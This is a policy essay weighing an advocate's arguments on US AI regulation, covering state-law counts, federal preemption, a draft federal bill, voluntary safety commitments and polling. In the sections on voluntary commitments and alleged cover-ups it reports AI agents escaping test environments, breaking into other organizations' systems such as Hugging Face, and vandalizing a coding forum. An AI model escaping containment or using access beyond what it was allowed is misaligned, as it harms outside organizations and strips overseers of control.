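The argument about China depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter. Mehta takes the competition seriously but sees "little evidence to date" that state laws have much effect on the pace of AI development, though fragmentation could become a bigger problem later. Mehta also fears that overriding state laws before federal ones exist would deepen public distrust and slow the adoption of AI in the United States while China pushes ahead with it. Mehta's reply is stronger than Branch's, because calling the rivalry "manufactured" commits Branch to a claim about geopolitics that the case for state laws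 doesn't need.

### How many state laws there are

White House adviser David Sacks defended preemption in March 2026 by citing 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures. Most bills never become law, so this number is a poor measure of what companies have to obey. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. CCIA, which favors preemption, similarly counts 131 enacted out of 1,134.

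*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, gives a higher number: 219 of 1,065 bills signed by August 2025. The Vanderbilt University database it uses evidently counts more kinds of law. States that Trump won in 2024 produced 62% of the signed bills, which makes it hard to describe AI legislation as a project of Democratic states. The paper also cites a tracker limited to rules that apply to private companies across sectors, which listed only six new laws by July 2025.

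Hayden counted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Many of them fund university programs, restrict government agencies or ban AI-generated child abuse material. Only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or for businesses that deploy AI, so most states had none. But if Hayden's two counts use similar definitions, about four-fifths of those 33 laws date from 2025, so the total is growing fast. It doesn't include the 2026 laws in Illinois and Connecticut.

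The number of state laws also doesn't show whether they conflict, and two contradictory statutes would cause more trouble than 33 compatible ones. Hayden argues that the state laws share common concerns and could serve as a template for Congress, but accepts that a narrowly written federal preemption clause could be useful.

### The vacuum argument and the Great American AI Act

Branch's fourth premise was strongest against the 2025 moratorium. In May 2025, Branch wrote, "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." That was a fair description. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress typically supplies a federal rule when it overrides state law on a new technology. They add that the Supreme Court lets Congress bar states from legislating in a field only if a federal scheme regulates the private parties in it.

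The Great American AI Act draft was a harder case for Branch because it imposed federal duties. Like the later FRONTIER Act, it would have required large developers to publish a safety framework, undergo audits and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. According to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, auditors would have needed a federal license, and developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. The three-year preemption covered only laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It left in place laws on the use of AI, generally applicable laws and common-law remedies.

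Branch called the draft "disastrous" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* and listed harms the draft did not address. Public Citizen also joined more than 130 groups in a letter that Demand Progress organized against the draft. The table compares Branch's list with the draft.

| Harm on Branch's list | Federal provision in the draft | Could states still act? |
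|---|---|---|
| Consumer fraud | Higher maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud, and tougher penalties when AI is used | Yes |
| Algorithmic, housing and employment discrimination | None | Yes for laws on use, but Colorado's new law was at risk |
| AI companions and youth mental health | None | Disputed |
| Deepfake exploitation | Support for tools that detect synthetic content | Largely, but a Texas ban on developing such systems was at risk |
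| Market concentration | None aimed at it | Yes, through general antitrust law |

Branch was wrong about fraud, which the draft did address. He was right that it offered no federal protection against most of the other harms, but this would have created a vacuum only where the draft also blocked states from filling the gap with their own laws.

How often that would have happened depends on the meaning of "development". The draft defined it as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety testing. Suppose a state forbids companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The law looks like a rule on use if a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, but if the company has to retrain the model to comply, a court might treat the law as a rule on development and strike it down.

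Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks courts would look at a law's practical effect in this way. The Supreme Court did so when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat, reasoning that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On this reading, it is unclear whether state child-safety laws for chatbots would survive. DLA Piper's lawyers expected companion-chatbot laws to be unaffected. This disagreement among specialists supports Branch's worry better than the list of harms does, because companies could have used the uncertainty to challenge state laws in court.

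Branch also complained that the draft would "defer to future federal testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks that do not yet exist". This was true of auditing, because the Commerce Department would first have had to write the rules and license auditors. But developers would have had to hire an auditor within a year of enactment, so if Congress had passed the draft in 2026, federal audits would have begun before Illinois's. The draft was weaker on incident reporting, as it would have extended the deadline for most reports in New York and Illinois from 72 hours to 15 days.

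In *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Branch told the Washington Examiner that the draft's measures would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the responsible federal center, gave it special hiring powers and let state attorneys general seek injunctions, so its sponsors had at least planned for enforcement. Bullock pointed out a more specific weakness, that the draft didn't make clear what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate. Branch also oversimplified in saying that Big Tech was "celebrating", because the industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

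Bullock nonetheless prefers federal oversight in this area. Illinois requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and developers pay the auditors, who could end up competing to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. This is a good reason for a federal law, but it has little to do with the patchwork, and Congress could create such a system without canceling stricter state requirements.

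Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would prevent laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more capable. Branch made the same point in saying that the draft would "freeze the most active source of AI accountability". This is Branch's best objection, because it holds even if every federal duty in the draft works as intended.

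Some Republicans in state government share it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, divides responsibility roughly that way. But Fiefia isn't waiting for Congress to act, and plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

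## Why Branch says voluntary commitments are not enough

Several of the largest AI companies published safety protocols before any state required them, so a law like Fiefia's would partly turn an existing promise into a legal duty. The table compares a voluntary commitment with a binding rule. The commitment is Anthropic's November 2026 decision to delay training its next model, and the rule is California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

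| | Anthropic's training delay | California's 15-day reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | Anthropic | The legislature |
| Who checks it? | Anthropic, and anyone it lets in | State officials |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic, at any time | The legislature |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff or customers | Civil penalties, if the attorney general sues |

A company that claims to keep a promise while breaking it may still face a claim for deception.

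Part of California's law falls between a voluntary commitment and a rule set by government, because a large developer writes its own safety framework but must then follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The law gave the Midas Project grounds for a legal complaint, but the dispute was still about what OpenAI had chosen to promise.

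### Branch's case against self-regulation

In the December 2025 testimony, Branch compared AI with social media. Technology companies had told Congress to rely on their expertise and to keep Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Branch listed the harms that followed, including algorithms that steered children toward self-harm and eating disorders, and concluded that the industry's promises "should not be taken at face value".

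The comparison with social media is a good reason to distrust promises, but it is less clear that early rules would have prevented the harm. One article Branch cites is headlined *Study: Social Media Probably can't be Fixed*. Section 230 was also a law, not a voluntary commitment, so the history is at least as much a warning against Congress granting immunity as against trusting promises. The comparison therefore applies best to the 2025 moratorium.

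Branch had made a similar complaint a month earlier about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, saying the company was "putting the pedal to the floor without regard for harms" (Fortune (2025)). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

In August, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, they asked governments to fund cyber defense and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI. Branch responded in a Public Citizen statement that if the threat was grave enough for urgent government action, it was also "serious enough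 to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability".

That doesn't quite follow, because the companies warned about models "around the world", and American rules can't reach a criminal who uses a foreign model. A hospital would need better defenses even if every American developer behaved perfectly. The summer's incidents strengthen Branch's argument, because the dangerous agents belonged to some of the companies asking for help. A rule on how those companies contain their own agents would have addressed that danger directly.

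In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and said that neither company was "acting responsibly". Branch responded that "calls for companies to voluntarily pause or slow down are not enough" and asked why Congress was not listening (Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*). After OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, Public Citizen called for civil and criminal investigations (*Big Tech’s Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*).

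Branch's remedies are scattered across these statements. The testimony asks for bias testing before deployment, for systems that outsiders can audit and people can contest, and for companies to bear responsibility when their products cause harm. In late July 2026 Branch added emergency federal powers, so that the government would not depend on a company to decide whether to "pause, contain, or disable" a dangerous model. The same release from Public Citizen asked Congress to consider four further mandates:

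- incident reporting
- independent safety evaluations
- cybersecurity standards for frontier systems
- oversight before the release of exceptionally capable models

The June 2026 draft bill that Branch called "disastrous" included audits and incident reports but left developers to write their own safety frameworks. In September, Public Citizen signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), asking Congress to create a federal floor and to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set the standards. These demands explain how Branch could oppose a bill that contained much of what Public Citizen wanted.

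Public Citizen has since sought a much more drastic remedy than the audits and reporting duties on Branch's list. In November it joined three other groups in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

### Are the existing protections "completely voluntary"?

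Branch's September statement said that the only protections in place in the United States "are completely voluntary". This is wrong, because California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier models. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called them the strongest state laws of their kind.

States can also use their general powers. In August 2026 a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for its records on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). Condon reported for the Associated Press that several states have subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. In its own lawsuit, Public Citizen accuses the companies of following an "unlawful path", which presupposes that some law already binds them.

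A possible federal example is the suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) calls it a "federal suspension." The law firm also describes Anthropic as suspending access, so it is unclear how much legal compulsion was involved.

Branch then wrote, more carefully and correctly, that the country has no comprehensive federal AI regulation. If Branch meant only federal protections, the complaint is mostly fair. But the broader wording undercuts Branch's case against preemption, because state laws would hardly be worth defending if they protected nobody.

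### Did companies cover up incidents?

Branch also said that AI companies "have covered up" cybersecurity incidents. The best evidence concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company when it had learned that its agents might be using outside websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

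The Hugging Face break-in is a weaker example of a cover-up, because OpenAI didn't know about it at first and so couldn't have been concealing it then. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. An August letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026) also criticized the company for failing to detect the incident for several days. The delay was a serious failure of monitoring.

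OpenAI controlled what outsiders learned afterward. According to a later letter from the Office of Representative Casar, OpenAI chose the investigators, gave them six days of supervised access, and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. But much of what the public knows came from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta themselves, and by British government researchers (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Branch's accusation is plausible for one OpenAI incident, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about AI companies in general.

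OpenAI's excuse also supports Branch's argument. California's reporting duty covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It may not cover an agent that breaks into a company or vandalizes a forum without hurting anyone. A broader mandatory reporting rule would have settled whether OpenAI had to disclose, and how quickly.

### Which companies are hypocrites?

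Branch's August statement accuses the companies of warning about AI while fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation". This charge of hypocrisy applies only to a company that has done both, and the five largest companies have quite different records.

Anthropic has warned loudly, but the second half of the charge mostly doesn't apply to it. In June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that the proposed ten-year moratorium was too blunt. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier-safety law, that September, before Governor Newsom signed it, and expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December. But it doesn't always side with Branch. In his Times article, Amodei suggested that a federal transparency standard could override state laws once it existed, and in 2024 Anthropic pressed California to soften SB 1047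 before concluding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI fits the charge much better, at least until late 2025. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That August it urged Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by committing to follow federal or European ones. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta both lobbied against SB 53. OpenAI has since become friendlier to state rules. It expressed support for the RAISE Act after New York had agreed to bring the bill closer to California's law, and its "reverse federalism" strategy of July 2026 relies on states passing similar laws.

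Meta has opposed regulation more consistently. It lobbied against SB 53 and set up a political committee aimed at California, where legislators were considering more than 50 AI bills, according to Tech Oversight's *OpenAI Sued for Wrongful Death, AI Super PAC Launched*. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step. But Meta has said less about catastrophic risk than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the complaint against it is more about opposition to regulation than about hypocrisy.

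The clearest evidence about Google and Microsoft concerns preemption. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. Google and Microsoft then signed the August 2026 letter asking for government help, so Branch's charge is reasonable. However, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the moratorium. The evidence on the two companies' role in lobbying over SB 53 and the RAISE Act is weaker, partly because trade associations did much of that lobbying.

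By September 2026, technology chief executives were themselves calling for AI regulation, which made critics in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) suspicious. Such calls mean little until a company supports a particular bill, preferably one that goes against its own interests.

### What voluntary measures achieve

The best argument for voluntary measures is that they can start before legislators agree on anything. Illinois's mandatory audits, for example, don't begin until 2028, but outside evaluators were already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI by late 2026.

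In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

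These arrangements let outsiders see things that a published safety report might omit. They are better than the six days of supervised access that OpenAI granted after the Hugging Face break-in. But a company still decides whom to invite and whether to renew. The redactions may be justified, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but readers can't check that. A law could keep the exception for secrets and let a regulator decide when it applies.

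Anthropic's training delay is a more demanding commitment. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The six weeks may still be useful if Anthropic fixes real weaknesses in that time. But the delay does very little to slow the whole field, which supports what Branch said in September about voluntary pauses.

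The federal government has its own voluntary system. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government has kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Federal reviewers may have security expertise and classified information that a private auditor lacks, but companies can decline to take part. Outsiders also can't tell how demanding the reviews are, so ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

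On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a further set of promises, which CBS News described as voluntary (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

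Both can be right. The agreement may get auditing started and show Congress which methods work. But the questions an auditor may ask limit what an audit can find, so a company that sets those questions can pass without learning much about its risks.

### Why a company might want binding rules

A company can sincerely want a law that requires something it won't do alone. Suppose two AI labs each choose whether to pause for safety work or keep racing. If both pause, each gains 3 points. If both race, neither gains anything. If only one pauses, it loses 2 points as customers leave, while its rival gains 4.

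Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, since racing earns it 4 points instead of 3 if the other pauses and 0 instead of −2 if the other races. So both race and get 0, although both would prefer to pause together. A law that makes both pause gives each lab 3 points, so a lab that asks for such a law while continuing to race isn't necessarily hypocritical.

Real labs may also care about their reputation or about safety for its own sake, and Anthropic did delay its training run without a promise from its rivals. American law can't bind Chinese labs either, which is one reason a company might resist domestic rules while supporting an international agreement.

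A company may also support regulation out of self-interest. If it already pays for audits, it loses little when a law requires them, while its rivals face a new expense. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could reflect both motives.

### What the public wants

Branch's testimony relies on polls to show that Americans reject self-regulation. In Gallup's September 2025 report, 97% agreed with a statement that is hard to oppose because it includes no tradeoff. Branch would have done better to cite the response to Gallup's tougher question, in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

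Branch's second figure, that 82% of voters don't trust technology executives to self-regulate, is much older. Branch took it and another finding, that 72% preferred slower AI development, from an August 2023 news story in The Hill. Both apparently come from a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. DailyAI covered the poll that month in *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). The question was about trust in executives, and people who distrust them may not trust Congress either.

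More recent polls mostly support Branch, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In an October 2025 poll, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems are safe before release. Only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", according to Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found bipartisan majorities for five proposals to regulate AI, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

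Public Citizen overstates voters' opposition to AI in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), which says that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment". When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about reading medical scans, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, and 14% wanted a human alone.
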